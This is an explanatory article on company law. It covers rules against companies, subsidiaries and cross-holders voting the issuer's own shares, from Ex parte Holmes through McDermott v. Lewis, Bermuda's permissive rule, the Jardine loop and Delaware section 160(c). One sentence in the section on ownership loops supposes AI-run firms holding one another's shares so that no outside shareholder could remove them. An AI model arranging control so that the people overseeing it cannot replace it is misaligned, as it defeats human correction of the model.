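# Legal limits on reciprocal voting and on subsidiaries voting parent-company shares

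## Why a company may not vote its own shares

Company law in many countries bars a company's managers from voting shares that the company holds in itself. To a degree that varies by country, the bar also covers shares held by a subsidiary or by another company in which the first has a large stake. Lawyers discuss the subject under names such as circular ownership, cross-shareholding and reciprocal voting. It matters in practice when a court, a regulator or a shareholder on the losing side of an election has to work out whether a particular block of shares should have counted.

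### Shares, directors and subsidiaries

A company raises money by issuing shares. Each share entitles its holder to part of any dividends the company pays, and most shares also carry a vote and are called voting shares. Shareholders elect directors, who appoint the officers who run the business. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act Providing a General Corporation Law*, passed in 1899 and the forerunner of the state's present statute, set out a typical version of this arrangement. It provided for a board of at least three directors, elected every year, with one vote for each share, cast in person or by proxy. The yearly election makes directors answerable to shareholders, who can replace them if they dislike how the company is run.

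The issuer is the company whose shares carry the disputed votes. A parent is a company that holds enough voting shares in another company, its subsidiary, to choose the subsidiary's directors. Treasury shares are shares that a company has issued, bought back and still holds.

### What 30% does to an election

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares with one vote each. Holders of 600 shares want new directors, and holders of the other 400 support the current ones. Before the meeting, the directors use the company's money to buy 300 of its shares, 180 from their critics and 120 from their supporters. The critics now hold 420 shares and the supporters 280, so people with their own money in the company still favor new directors 60 to 40. But if the directors may vote the 300 shares in the treasury, they win by 580 votes to 420.

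| | Votes for new directors | Votes for the sitting directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the purchase | 600 | 400 |
| After it, with the 300 shares silent | 420 | 280 |
| After it, with the directors voting the 300 | 420 | 580 |
| After it, with a subsidiary voting the 300 | 420 | 580 |

More generally, if the issuer holds a fraction *t* of the shares and its directors vote them, challengers need more than 1 / (2(1 − *t*)) of all the other shares to win. That is a little over 71% when *t* is 30% and about 83% when *t* is 40%. At 50%, the challengers cannot win even if every other shareholder joins them. The directors used the company's money rather than their own to acquire these votes, so the challengers, as shareholders, bore part of the cost.

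In the last row of the table, a subsidiary buys the 300 shares, rather than the company itself. The directors have the company set up a wholly owned subsidiary and give it cash for the purchase. The shares legally belong to a separate person with its own board, but the parent chooses that board, and the parent's directors decide how the parent votes. The 300 votes are therefore cast the same way as before, and the count is again 580 to 420.

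### The rule in the American courts

The earliest reported American decision on whether a company may vote its own shares is the New York Supreme Court's *Ex parte Holmes* (1826). Members of the finance committee of the Tradesmen's Insurance Company had acquired a majority of its stock through dealings with a bank in Hoboken, New Jersey, of which one of them was president, and had pledged most or all of that stock to the bank. The bank came to owe the insurer about $155,900. When the insurer's directors discovered where the company's funds were and feared losing them, they accepted 1,582 of the pledged shares in payment of $79,100 of the debt. Three trustees held the shares for the company. At the next election, two trustees voted all the shares over the third's objection, and eleven directors won their seats because of those votes.

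Counsel for those directors argued that no statute or common-law rule prohibited the vote, and that an Act of 1825 told election inspectors to let people vote the shares that stood in their names on the company's books. The judges agreed that the Act's words were broad enough to cover trustees. But they treated the company as the real owner, and held that nobody could vote stock that a company owned in this way. Otherwise officers could use the stock at elections, "securing themselves against the possibility of removal". The judges set aside the election of the eleven and ordered a new one, but made no order for costs because the question was new.

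One lasting feature of the decision is that the directors' good faith did not make the votes valid. The judges accepted that a company may have to take its own stock to avoid a loss, and that it may keep the stock with trustees until it can sell. But T. A. Emmet, counsel for the challengers, had argued that buying stock in order to vote it was no different from buying it for another reason and then using it to control the election, and the result is consistent with his argument.

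The other is a remark the judges made in passing, that if anyone could vote such stock, it would have to be all the stockholders, each in proportion to his interest. In the example above, the critics would then get 180 of the 300 votes and the supporters 120, for a total of 600 to 400. Leaving the shares out of the count gives 420 to 280, the same proportion. So excluding them restores the balance among the real investors without anyone having to divide up the votes.

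The same court soon clarified the scope of *Holmes*. In *Ex parte Willocks* (1827), it said that a shareholder who pledges stock for a debt may continue to vote it, and that it had looked beyond the company's books in *Holmes* because directors might otherwise control an election "through the funds of the institution". Chief Justice Savage explained in *In re Barker* (1831) that the problem in *Holmes* was that the company owned the stock and its officers controlled it, not that a trustee had voted in place of a beneficiary.

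*Holmes* dealt with a trust, and later nineteenth-century cases from Louisiana, Massachusetts and California dealt with agents and pledges. Chancellor Allen (1987) collected these cases in *Speiser v. Baker*, a Delaware decision that gives the fullest judicial history of the rule, and singled out an 1888 Ohio judgment, *Allen v. De Lagerberger*, for its reasoning. The trial judge, William Howard Taft, later President and Chief Justice of the United States, compared votes with dividends. A dividend on shares that the company owns returns to its treasury, so every shareholder benefits in proportion. A vote on those shares cannot be returned to the shareholders in that way. The directors would cast it, which would give people in office "the means of keeping themselves in power".

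If a company could vote its own shares, its directors would decide how to vote them. This would take a power that belongs to all the shareholders, who collectively own the company, and give it to the directors, who merely act for the company and whom the election is supposed to judge. The company's ownership of the shares therefore does not justify letting the directors vote them, even though voting usually comes with ownership.

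### From treasury shares to subsidiaries

By Taft's time legislatures had begun to write the rule into general incorporation statutes. Delaware did so in 1883. Delaware Lawyer (2021) records a general incorporation law in the state from 1875, though Allen knew of none before the 1883 Act. Section 24 of the 1899 Act stated the rule in a single sentence, which barred anyone from voting shares "belonging to the corporation", whether "directly or indirectly".

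None of the cases up to this point involved a subsidiary, and the reason is simple. Until very late in the century American companies generally had no power to own shares in other companies, so a board that wanted to vote its own company's stock had to find a trustee, an agent or a pledge. New Jersey changed this. Chief Justice Gummere (1908), in *State v. Atlantic City*, set out the steps: in 1893 the legislature let companies formed under its general Act buy and hold the shares of other companies, and in 1896 it extended the power to "any corporation". The statute set no ceiling on the size of the holding, so the court would not read one in, and a company was free to buy a controlling stake. (Gummere left open whether it could buy every last share.)

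Delaware followed in 1899. Section 133 of the General Assembly's Act let every company formed under it own and vote the shares of any other. Section 24 of the same Act forbade a company to vote its own stock, but a board could now try to comply with that section while using section 133 to vote the stock through another company. The power survives in modern form in the Delaware Code's *Powers respecting securities of other corporations or entities* (2012).

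The New Jersey courts heard a case about a subsidiary that held its parent's shares. The United States Silver Corporation, formed in 1902, bought about 90,000 common shares of the International Silver Company. International then bought all the stock of United States Silver, and the two companies proposed that one of them vote the shares at International's next annual meeting. The owner of 400 International shares sued to stop them. In *O'Connor v. International Silver Co*, Chief Justice Gummere (1905) held that neither company could vote the shares, and the ten judges sitting with him agreed.

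The court reached that result on narrow grounds. New Jersey law required every director to hold some stock in the company he directed. Once International owned all the stock of United States Silver, the subsidiary's directors held none and lost their seats, which left no one with authority to cast its vote. International could not vote the 90,000 shares either. If it did not own them, it had no vote because only owners vote, and if it did own them, section 38 of New Jersey's Act, worded almost exactly like Delaware's section 24, forbade it to vote. The first half of this reasoning applies only when the parent owns every share. If International had left each of the subsidiary's directors some stock, the board would have stayed in office and the court would have had to decide the harder question of whether a subsidiary with a working board may vote its parent's shares. Delaware's Court of Chancery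 answered that question in 1934, in *Italo Petroleum Corp. v. Producers Oil Corp.*, where Chancellor Wolcott treated stock held by a 99%-owned subsidiary as the parent's own.

### Entrenchment and creditors

Besides preventing entrenchment, in which directors make themselves impossible to remove, restrictions on a company holding its own shares protect creditors. Creditors can usually be paid only from the company's assets. When a company buys back its shares, it pays cash to shareholders and receives a claim on itself, which is worth very little to creditors if the business fails. The principle of capital maintenance limits such purchases by requiring that money paid in by shareholders stay in the company to protect creditors.

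The 1899 Act dealt with the two concerns in separate provisions. Section 18 prohibited companies from paying out their capital to stockholders except as the Act allowed. Directors who broke this rule were personally liable for up to six years, to the company and, if it became insolvent, to its creditors. Section 15 barred a company from buying or holding its own stock unless this was necessary to prevent a loss on an existing debt, which is roughly what the insurance company's directors had done in *Holmes*. Section 24, the voting rule, applied to any shares a company still held.

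The two concerns do not always arise together. If a company buys its own voting shares out of ample profits, it may do its creditors no harm, but its directors could still use those shares to stay in office. If it spends its last cash on non-voting shares, the creditors suffer but the next election is unaffected. Anyone judging a block of shares therefore needs to know which concern the rule addresses. A rule against entrenchment can remove the vote and let the holder keep the shares and dividends, while a rule that protects creditors has to stop or undo the purchase.

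### Three legal devices, and the ownership loop

A vote is suspended when the law forbids a shareholder to cast it even though the shareholder still owns the share. Delaware courts call such votes "sterilized". Legislatures have addressed the problem in three ways, two of which suspend votes.

- A control test suspends votes because the issuer controls the company that holds its shares, and both section 160(c) of Delaware's present statute and New York's Banking Law, in the text that the New York State Senate publishes, draw the line at a majority of that company's voting shares.
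- A reciprocal-holding test suspends votes because the issuer owns more than a set fraction of the holder, even if it does not control it.
- A ban on acquisition forbids the subsidiary, or the company on the other side of a mutual holding, to own the shares in the first place.

The second device exists because a shareholder may have reason to vote with a company's management even if the company does not control it. If two companies each own 30% of the other, neither may be able to dictate to the other, but each management has an obvious interest in supporting the other, because the other will vote on its future.

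All these arrangements are ownership loops, chains of shareholdings that lead from a company through one or more others back to itself. The shortest loop consists of a parent and a subsidiary that owns some of the parent's shares. A longer one might run from A to B to C and back to A. An outside holder is a shareholder that is not a company in the loop. In most loops, outside holders own a good part of the shares, and the voting limits exist largely for their benefit. In a fully closed loop, the companies own all of one another's shares, so there are no outside holders.

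Suppose AI systems in practice made several firms' business decisions, including how each firm votes the shares it owns. Would these rules stop such AI-run firms from holding one another's shares in a loop, so that no outside shareholder could remove their management?

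## Deciding which country's law applies

Delaware law bars a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, but some other jurisdictions allow it. A court must therefore decide which law applies before it can decide whether the subsidiary may vote its shares. Courts usually apply the law of the place where the issuer is incorporated, regardless of where the shareholder is based. For example, a Delaware subsidiary that holds shares in its Bermuda parent may vote them if Bermuda law allows it.

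American lawyers call this the internal affairs doctrine. It covers relations among a company, its directors, its officers and its shareholders, including who may vote. It does not cover things that individuals also do, such as signing contracts or causing accidents. For those, courts usually choose a law based on the facts of each case. Voting has to be governed by a single law because a large company's shareholders live in many places. If the law of each shareholder's home applied, one election would be subject to dozens of different rules and its result would be uncertain.

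When a subsidiary's vote of its parent's shares is disputed, the vote is an internal affair of the parent because it elects the parent's directors, so the parent's law governs it. The subsidiary's law may still govern other matters, such as whether the subsidiary could properly spend its money on the shares.

### McDermott v. Lewis

The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *McDermott Inc. v. Lewis* (1987). In 1982 an engineering and marine construction group reorganized under McDermott International, a Panamanian company with its executive offices in New Orleans. McDermott International offered its own shares for those of McDermott Incorporated, a Delaware company ("McDermott Delaware"), and holders of 89.59% of the Delaware shares accepted. McDermott International ended up owning 92% of McDermott Delaware, which in turn held about 10% of the votes in its new parent. Public shareholders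 held the other 90%.

The stated main purpose was to shield foreign earnings from United States income tax. But McDermott International's prospectus also told investors that the company would direct how the subsidiary voted its 10%, and that management could use those votes against a takeover if it thought this best for stockholders. With a 10% block voting with management, challengers need almost 56% of the remaining votes to win.

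Two stockholders of McDermott Delaware, Harry Lewis and Nina Altman, sued. The Court of Chancery agreed with them that the subsidiary could not vote. Delaware and Louisiana both forbade the practice, and the judge thought Panama had in effect declined to apply its own law to a company like this one.

Panama's control test, in Article 35 of a 1970 cabinet decree, suspended the votes on an issuer's shares held by any company in which the issuer owned a majority. But Article 37 applied this rule only to companies that had registered with Panama's National Securities Commission or whose shares were sold on the market there. Officials took the second condition to mean sales to more than ten people a year. McDermott International met neither condition. A practicing Panamanian lawyer and the deans of two law schools all gave opinions that its subsidiary could vote.

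One of the deans considered an older provision that barred shares a company had acquired in itself from being represented at meetings "directly or indirectly". He read it as applying only to shares the company itself had bought. In *Italo*, Delaware's Chancellor had drawn the opposite conclusion from very similar words. Lewis and Altman could have argued this, but they offered no evidence of Panamanian law, and the Supreme Court accepted the three opinions as uncontradicted. Anyone who challenges a vote under foreign law needs their own expert.

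The stockholders relied instead on *Norlin Corp. v. Rooney, Pace Inc.*, a 1984 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Norlin was a Panamanian company run from New York. Facing a hostile bid, it transferred 828,395 voting shares to a wholly owned subsidiary, the last of several steps meant to give holders friendly to management 49% of the votes. The Second Circuit applied New York's ban. Because Article 37 exempted Norlin from the Panamanian rule, the court concluded that Panama had no real interest in the matter and that the two laws did not conflict.

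The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that reading because Article 37 limited three articles of the decree and left the rest of Panamanian company law in force. Panama had therefore kept its authority over these companies while allowing them something it forbade to others. The judges also objected that the *Norlin* court had overlooked an earlier Second Circuit decision applying the internal affairs doctrine, and pointed out that a 10% stake created in a reorganization was much milder than a 49% stake used to defend against a bidder.

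The judges also held that the United States Constitution generally requires courts to follow the doctrine. They reasoned that due process entitles directors and shareholders to know in advance which law will judge them. The commerce clause, which limits the burdens a state may place on interstate and foreign trade, would mean little if all fifty states could apply their own voting rules to one foreign company. The judges added that the holders who tendered their shares had chosen Panamanian law.

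The constitutional part of the ruling is less secure than the rest. The court conceded in a footnote that the clause requiring states to respect one another's laws gives a Panamanian company no rights. Its main argument was that McDermott International had no offices, staff, assets or meetings in Delaware. That argument does not apply to Louisiana, where the company had its headquarters. The judges also ruled out Louisiana law, but without weighing what interest Louisiana might have. A court in another state is free to read the federal Constitution differently.

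By the time the decision came out, the subsidiary had already lost its vote because McDermott International had registered with the Panamanian commission, which made Article 35 apply. An exemption that covered one year's meeting may therefore not cover the next. The judges decided the case on the earlier facts because of its importance to Delaware law. Syfert's *McDermott Inc. v. Lewis*, an entry in an index of later citations, shows the Court of Chancery still relying on the decision in 2020, in a dispute about a Nevada company's charter.

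### Bermuda's permissive rule

Panama exempted some companies from a ban, but Bermuda had no ban at all, as the Supreme Court of Bermuda made clear in *In the Matter of Orient-Express Hotels Limited* (2010). Orient-Express Hotels was a Bermuda company whose class A shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange and carried a tenth of a vote each. Its wholly owned subsidiary had paid one cent a share for 18,044,478 class B shares, which carried one vote each and gave it about 70% of all the votes.

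In October 2008, a group of investment funds proposed a resolution to treat the B shares as treasury shares. Holders of 96% of the participating A shares supported it, casting about 3 million votes, but the subsidiary cast its 18 million votes against it.

In court, the funds cited *Ex parte Holmes* and the American cases that followed it. The judge held that Bermuda takes its common law from England, and that English judges had never adopted the American rule. In *Kirby v. Wilkins* (1929), an English court had let a trustee vote shares as the company directed, which *Holmes* forbade. A 1948 English statute banned subsidiaries from holding their parents' shares. Bermuda's drafters later borrowed other sections of that statute but not the ban, and the judge took the omission to be deliberate. A Bermuda court had also held in 1989 that a subsidiary could buy its parent's shares.

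The judge accepted that shareholders might still have a claim if directors used the votes oppressively, but he found no evidence of that. Most of the A shares voted at the 2009 annual meeting were cast for the sitting directors, so the directors had not needed the subsidiary's votes to stay in office.

### The Jardine loop

The best-known Bermuda loop lasted more than three decades. Jardine Matheson (2021) announced in March of that year that it would end the loop. At the time, Jardine Matheson owned 84.9% of Jardine Strategic, which owned 59.3% of Jardine Matheson. Outside holders owned the remaining 40.7%, so they could not have outvoted Jardine Strategic even if they had all voted together.

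The company traced the arrangement to restructurings in the 1980s and described its purpose as the group's "long-term stability". Hughes, in *Jardines restructuring sends mixed signals to investors*, wrote more bluntly that the group built the structure to ward off corporate raiders and that it protected the founder's descendants for decades. The two descriptions are compatible, because stable ownership, for a company that fears a takeover, largely means that outsiders cannot buy control.

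To unwind the loop, Jardine Matheson offered US$33 a share, 20.2% above the last closing price, for the 15% of Jardine Strategic it did not own, or about US$5.5 billion in total. The deal needed 75% of the votes cast at a Jardine Strategic meeting. Jardine Matheson already had 85% and had promised to vote in favor, so the minority could not block it. The purchase took effect on 14 April 2021, according to a second announcement by Jardine Matheson (2021). In its annual report for that year, under *Corporate Governance*, the company set out a plan to cancel Jardine Strategic's holding after the annual meeting in May 2022, if shareholders approved.

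Jardine Matheson expected the cancellation to raise the stake of the founding families and related interests from about 17.5% of its shares to about 43%. They would not have to buy any shares, because cancelling the loop's shares makes everyone else's stake proportionally larger. The company said the families' commitment would now provide the stability that the loop had provided before. Insiders thus gave up the loop at a time and price they chose, when they could probably keep control without it.

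### Bermuda companies that still disclose such votes

The practice continued after the Jardine loop ended. Everest Group is a Bermuda insurer listed in New York, and its subsidiary Everest Re Advisors holds 9,719,971 of its shares. According to Everest Group's *Proxy Statement 2025* (2025), the company's bye-laws cap the subsidiary's votes at 5,185,436, or 9.9% of all shares outstanding. That was nearly 11% of the votes available at the 2025 meeting. If everyone voted and the subsidiary opposed them, challengers would have needed about 56% of the remaining votes to win a majority.

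The subsidiary probably voted again in 2026. Everest Group's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives 40,021,446 as the number of shares represented at the May meeting, while Everest Group's *Form 10-K* (2026) gives 40,390,151 as the number outstanding on 1 February. Together, these figures imply a turnout of 99%, which would be extraordinary for a public company. More likely, the February figure leaves out the subsidiary's shares and the meeting figure includes some of them. Subtracting a block of about 5 million shares from the meeting figure gives a more ordinary turnout of 87%. The block did not decide any outcome, since even the least popular director received 34.4 million votes in favour and 4 million against.

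### What limits the choice of a permissive law

If the place of incorporation determines which law applies, a board that wants to vote its own company's shares could incorporate the company in a country that allows this, though three things might prevent it from doing so.

A state where a company does business may apply its own rules to the company even if it was formed elsewhere. In *Western Air Lines v. Sobieski* (1961), a California court let a state official require a Delaware company with major ties to California to keep cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate. California later took a similar approach in section 2115 of its Corporations Code, which applies selected parts of the state's company law to some companies formed elsewhere. Anyone relying on section 2115 should check that those parts include the rule on subsidiaries' votes. *Norlin* shows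 that such a rule can prevent a large block of shares from being voted. But the company must have substantial local business, and the court must be willing to depart from the internal affairs doctrine. The Delaware Supreme Court found that courts had rarely done so in the 26 years after *Western Air Lines*. A holding company that keeps its offices and meetings in Bermuda faces little risk from these statutes.

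Stock exchanges have restrained boards even less. Orient-Express and Everest both traded in New York while their subsidiaries held votes in them, and Jardine Matheson had listings in London and Singapore. Orient-Express warned investors as early as its 2000 prospectus that directors acting together would be able to control most matters. That warning counted against the funds when they sued, because the Supreme Court of Bermuda held that they had known what they were buying and could sell at any time. The Panamanian registration in *McDermott* did stop a subsidiary from voting, but only because Panama's legislation tied its voting ban to registration.

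Shareholder approval is a stronger limit, at least for a company that already has outside shareholders. Moving to another jurisdiction generally requires a shareholder vote, and the old law still governs that vote. If the company is leaving Delaware, a majority-owned subsidiary cannot vote its shares in the parent, so the directors cannot use those shares to approve a move that would free them from this restriction. Outside shareholders who hold most of the remaining votes can block the move.

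They have no such veto if an insider controls those votes. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Best Lock Corporation Shareholder Litigation* (2001) summarizes a complaint, not findings at trial, about such a case. Russell Best controlled about 54% of a family lock company's parent, and in 1995 he had the parent and its subsidiary move from Washington State to Delaware. Minority shareholders alleged that he wanted Delaware's easier merger rules, which required a majority vote rather than two-thirds. He later merged the companies without calling a shareholder meeting, and the minority received cash for their shares. The court had already ruled that claims over events in 1994 and 1995 came too late.

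Little stops founders from choosing a permissive law before anyone else invests, and shareholder approval then does not protect later investors. Orient-Express had a single shareholder, Sea Containers, when it created its two classes of shares. The Supreme Court of Bermuda treated that shareholder's consent as an answer to later complaints about the directors' conflict of interest. People who bought shares afterward never had a vote on the structure.

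### Two worked examples

Suppose a Bermuda parent owns 80% of a Delaware company that holds 12% of the votes in the parent. Bermuda law governs because the parent issued the shares, so the subsidiary may vote them, subject to any cap in the parent's bye-laws like Everest's. A Delaware court should reach this result under *McDermott* if the parent has no ties to Delaware. If the parent runs its business from New York or California, a challenger could sue there and argue for local law, with *Norlin* as the best precedent. If the parent were Panamanian, the court would also have to check whether, by the time of the meeting, it had registered with Panama's securities commission or sold shares on the market there.

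If the positions are reversed, and a Bermuda subsidiary holds 12% of the votes in a Delaware parent that owns 80% of the subsidiary's voting shares, Delaware law governs. Section 160(c) suspends the subsidiary's votes because the parent holds a majority of its voting shares. The section covers any corporation the issuer controls in this way, wherever it was formed, so the subsidiary cannot vote even though Bermuda law would have let it. Other statutes are less clear about foreign holders, as the dispute over the Australian subsidiaries of Korea Zinc, a Korean metals company, has shown.

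## Testing for control under Delaware section 160(c)

Once Delaware law governs a dispute, the next step is to test the holder of the shares against section 160(c). As it now stands in the Delaware Code, the section takes away the vote on an issuer's shares, and leaves them out of the quorum, if they belong to:

- the issuer itself;
- another corporation, if the issuer directly or indirectly holds most of the shares "entitled to vote" for its directors; or
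- any other entity, if the issuer holds a majority of its voting power, directly or indirectly, or otherwise controls it.

A final sentence preserves a corporation's right to vote stock that it holds as a fiduciary, meaning for someone else's benefit. (A quorum is the minimum number of shares that must be represented before a meeting can do business.)

Anyone can usually apply section 160(c) by counting the issuer's votes in the company that holds its shares. The hard cases arise when the issuer has supplied most of that company's money but has few of its votes. These cases depend on the meaning of "belong to", a phrase that is older than the majority test.

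### How the wording developed

In *Italo Petroleum* (1934), one side argued that the 1899 ban on voting shares "belonging to the corporation", "directly or indirectly", did not cover a 99%-owned subsidiary's shares in its parent, because those shares belonged to the subsidiary. Allen explains in *Speiser v. Baker* that Chancellor Wolcott read "directly or indirectly" as describing ownership rather than voting, so the ban covered shares that the company owned through someone else. Wolcott thought it unreasonable to insist on the subsidiary's separate legal personality when the people running the parent would dictate its vote. Because the stake was 99%, he did not have to decide how small a stake would still be enough for the ban to apply.

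In 1967 the legislature adopted a majority test, which barred another corporation from voting the issuer's shares if the issuer held most of the shares entitled to elect that corporation's directors. The new text left out the phrase "directly or indirectly", so a parent that placed a holding company between itself and the subsidiary could argue that it held none of the subsidiary's shares. The legislature restored the phrase in 1970, but applied it to how the issuer held its stake in the other corporation rather than to how someone voted the stock, as in the 1899 text. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 106* later replaced all of section 160, but the same majority test was in force when Allen decided *Speiser* in 1987.

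Until 2021 the test mentioned only corporations, although an issuer can just as easily control a partnership or a limited liability company. The legislature extended the test to these other entities from 1 August 2021, with no votes against, according to Open States' record of *SB 113* (2021). The Delaware Code lists two later acts that amended section 160, but the clause on other entities still has the wording that Cogency Global's *Delaware Amends Business Entity Statutes* quoted when the change was new.

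The amendment also raised the question of whether a challenger can argue that an issuer "otherwise" controls a corporate holder without having a majority of its votes. For example, an issuer with 45% of the votes might in practice pick the holder's board because the other shareholders are scattered and rarely vote. The text applies "otherwise" to "any other entity", which most naturally means an entity that is not a corporation, because any other reading would make the separate clause on corporations redundant. Bloomberg Law's *2021 Amendments to the DGCL and Delaware’s Alternative Entity Statutes* (2021), an article by four lawyers at a Delaware firm, also describes the change as concerning non-corporate holders.

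The bill's synopsis helps the challenger somewhat, because it describes the amendment as covering any other entity, "whether a corporation or non-corporate entity". But it also describes control as a majority of the voting power or a right to appoint the governing body or to act as that body. An issuer with 45% has influence over the board but no right to appoint it, so the challenger would probably lose.

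### Counting the votes in the holder

The test for a corporate holder depends on votes, regardless of the number of shares or the amount invested. Under section 212(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, where some shares carry more or less than one vote, a majority of the shares means a majority of the votes. Suppose the holder has outstanding 100 shares with ten votes each and 900 with one vote each. An issuer that owns only the ten-vote shares has a tenth of the shares but 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or about 53%, so the holder may not vote the issuer's stock. An issuer with exactly half the votes does not have a majority.

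The phrase "directly or indirectly" extends the test along a chain of companies. Suppose a parent owns 60% of company A, and A owns 60% of company B. The parent chooses A's directors, who choose B's, so the parent indirectly holds A's majority stake in B, even though its economic interest in B is only 36%. B therefore may not vote any shares it owns in the parent.

The result is less certain when a parent holds shares both directly and through a subsidiary. Suppose a parent holds 30% of a company's votes directly and another 25% through a subsidiary of which it owns 80%. If the whole 25% counts, the parent has 55% and the control test is met. If only 80% of the subsidiary's votes count, the parent has exactly 50% and the test is not met. The section does not specify which method to use. Counting the whole 25% suits its purpose better, because the parent's directors can decide how the subsidiary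 casts all of those votes.

Section 160(c) also does not give a date for measuring control. Section 213 lets a board set the record date between 10 and 60 days before a meeting, which leaves time to sell part of a stake. An issuer might own 52% of a subsidiary on the record date and 49% when the polls open. A challenger should find out the size of the stake on both days and, if it fell, who bought the shares.

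### Speiser v. Baker

Health-Chem Corporation was an operating business listed on the American Stock Exchange. Public shareholders owned 40% of its stock, its president Marvin Speiser 10%, and Leon Baker 8%. The remaining 42% belonged to Health Med Corporation, which had no other substantial asset.

Speiser and Baker each owned half of Health Med's common stock. Health-Chem, through its wholly owned subsidiary Medallion, owned Health Med preferred stock that received 95% of any dividends but carried only about 9% of the votes. Medallion could convert it at any time into common stock with 95% of the votes, but never did. As long as the two men agreed, they could add Health Med's 42% of the votes in Health-Chem to their own 18% and outvote the public by 60 to 40. According to Allen, the two men together owned less than 35% of Health-Chem's equity.

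Speiser and Baker then fell out. Each had about 45.5% of the votes in Health Med, so Medallion's 9% would decide any contest between them. As Medallion's president, Speiser could use those votes, which Health-Chem owned, to remove Baker, the only other director of Health Med. He would then have controlled a majority of Health-Chem's votes by himself, through Health Med's 42% and his own 10%.

Baker could block a Health Med meeting by staying away, because the company's charter required a majority of each class of stock to be present. Speiser sued to compel a meeting. Allen ordered it, since Delaware stockholders have an almost absolute right to an annual election and Baker's likely defeat was no reason to deny Speiser a meeting. He still had to decide Baker's counterclaim, which sought a declaration that Health Med could not vote its 42% stake in Health-Chem.

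Baker argued that an unconditional right to convert preferred stock into shares with 95% of the votes was itself an indirect holding of a majority. Speiser replied that the stock remained preferred stock, with 9% of the votes, until someone converted it. Allen agreed with Speiser, reasoning that lawyers plan companies around the exact terms of the statute and should be able to comply by doing what it literally requires. "Entitled to vote" has a settled technical meaning, and Health-Chem was not entitled to cast most of the votes in Health Med.

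But falling outside the majority test does not guarantee a holder a vote. The statute also covered shares "belonging to the corporation", a phrase with no settled technical meaning, so Allen looked to its history. Courts since *Ex parte Holmes* had applied the rule to trustees, agents and pledgees. In his view, the 1967 amendment created a conclusive presumption that shares belong to the issuer when the issuer controls a majority of the votes in the corporation holding them. He found no sign that the legislature also meant that shares could never belong to the issuer when it held less than a majority. On that reading, boards could have safely entrenched themselves through a corporate subsidiary, while the statute's general words still stopped them from doing so through a trust.

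For three reasons, Allen thought the Health-Chem shares held by Health Med could belong to Health-Chem. Health-Chem's 95% interest was close to the 99% in *Italo*. Accounting rules required Health-Chem to record Health Med's holding as treasury shares, and Allen thought a company would struggle to persuade a court that such shares were not its own. The investment also had no use except to control votes in Health-Chem.

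This goes further than *Italo*. Wolcott's reasoning depended on the parent's power to dictate the subsidiary's vote. Health-Chem, with 9%, could not dictate anything to Health Med, though it could have obtained that power by converting. In both cases, the issuer's capital paid for almost all of the block and its managers had the use of the votes. Allen's reading therefore considers whose capital funded the block as well as who has the right to elect directors.

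Allen's reading reduces the certainty that he had just praised. A lawyer who keeps an issuer's stake in a holder of its shares below half of the votes can no longer be sure that the holder may vote those shares. Allen limited this uncertainty by holding only that such shares may belong to the issuer "in some circumstances", and the facts of his case were extreme. Those facts offer little help to someone challenging a holder that runs a real business and in which the issuer has 60% of the equity but 40% of the votes.

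Since the 2021 amendment, defenders of such a block can also argue that the legislature has twice defined the holders it wants to cover, and a court might treat that list as complete. The better view is that *Speiser* remains good law, because the section still suspends the votes on shares that "belong to" the issuer, in a clause separate from both tests of control, and the legislature described its amendment as a clarification.

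Allen refused to dismiss Baker's counterclaim, but he never finally ruled that Health Med could not vote. At that stage he had to assume that the facts Baker alleged were true. The opinion is good authority for what "belonging to" can mean, but Baker still had to prove his case.

Nor does one of its figures match a simple recount. With Health Med's 42% out of the count, 58 of every 100 votes remain:

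| | Share of votes if Health Med votes | Share if it may not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public shareholders | 40% | 69.0% |
| Speiser | 10% | 17.2% |
| Baker | 8% | 13.8% |
| Health Med | 42% | none |

The opinion gives the public's share after the change as 65.6% without showing the calculation. The figure may reflect economic interests. Speiser and Baker owned 5% of Health Med, and crediting them with that part of its Health-Chem stock brings the public's share down to 66.6%, still one percentage point above the opinion's figure. The difference does not affect the result, since the public would have had a clear majority on any of these figures. If everyone else had opposed Speiser, he would have won by 52 votes to 48 with Health Med's block and lost by 48 to 10 without it.

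### Why the shares also leave the quorum

Unless a company's charter or bylaws provide otherwise, section 216 sets the quorum at a majority of the shares entitled to vote. Suspended shares do not count, so a Health-Chem meeting would need more than 29 of the remaining 58 votes. The public's 40 votes would be enough even if both Speiser and Baker stayed away.

Suppose instead that the law barred Health Med's shares from voting but still included them in the total. A quorum would then require more than 50 of every 100 shares, and only 58 could count toward it. Either man could block the meeting by himself, because the others would have exactly 50 without Baker and 48 without Speiser. The sitting directors could then stay in office without winning an election, because none would be held.

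Counting the shares that cannot vote toward a quorum would be just as bad. Health Med's 42 shares and Speiser's 10 would form a quorum alone, and Speiser could elect the board with the only ten votes cast, because the default rule requires only a plurality to elect directors.

The same exclusion helps shareholders who act without a meeting. Unless the charter forbids it, section 228 lets shareholders act by written consent if the signers hold as many votes as they would need at a meeting where every share entitled to vote was present and voted. For a decision that takes a simple majority, the public shareholders, who had 40 votes, would need more than 29 rather than more than 50. However, they could not use written consents for the annual election of directors unless consent was unanimous or every board seat was vacant.

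### Shares held for someone else

The exception for fiduciaries exists mainly for companies such as banks, which manage trusts for customers. A bank's trust department may hold the bank's own stock for a customer's family. The customer's money paid for the shares and the family receives the dividends, so the shares do not belong to the bank in the sense that concerned the court in *Holmes*. A board cannot use the exception to vote stock that trustees hold for the company itself, as the trustees in *Holmes* did, because the company would be both issuer and beneficiary.

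In 1967 the fiduciary exception protected only a corporation voting its own stock. It now protects "any corporation" voting any stock it holds as a fiduciary, so a bank's subsidiary may vote its parent's shares for a customer. The section does not require the customer to direct the vote, so the bank's officers may cast it in an election of the bank's own directors. The customer's protection comes from trust law.

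When the legislature extended the ban to other entities in 2021, it did not widen the exception, which still refers to "any corporation". A trust company that is organized as a partnership and controlled by the issuer is not literally a corporation, so it would have to argue that the shares it holds for customers do not belong to it.

### Fiduciary duty as a second check

Allen also had an independent reason for letting Baker's case continue, the duty of loyalty that directors and officers owe their company. This duty requires them to use their powers for the company and its shareholders rather than for themselves. Delaware judges read the corporation statute closely and literally, but in applying this duty they look past technicalities to whether the conduct was fair.

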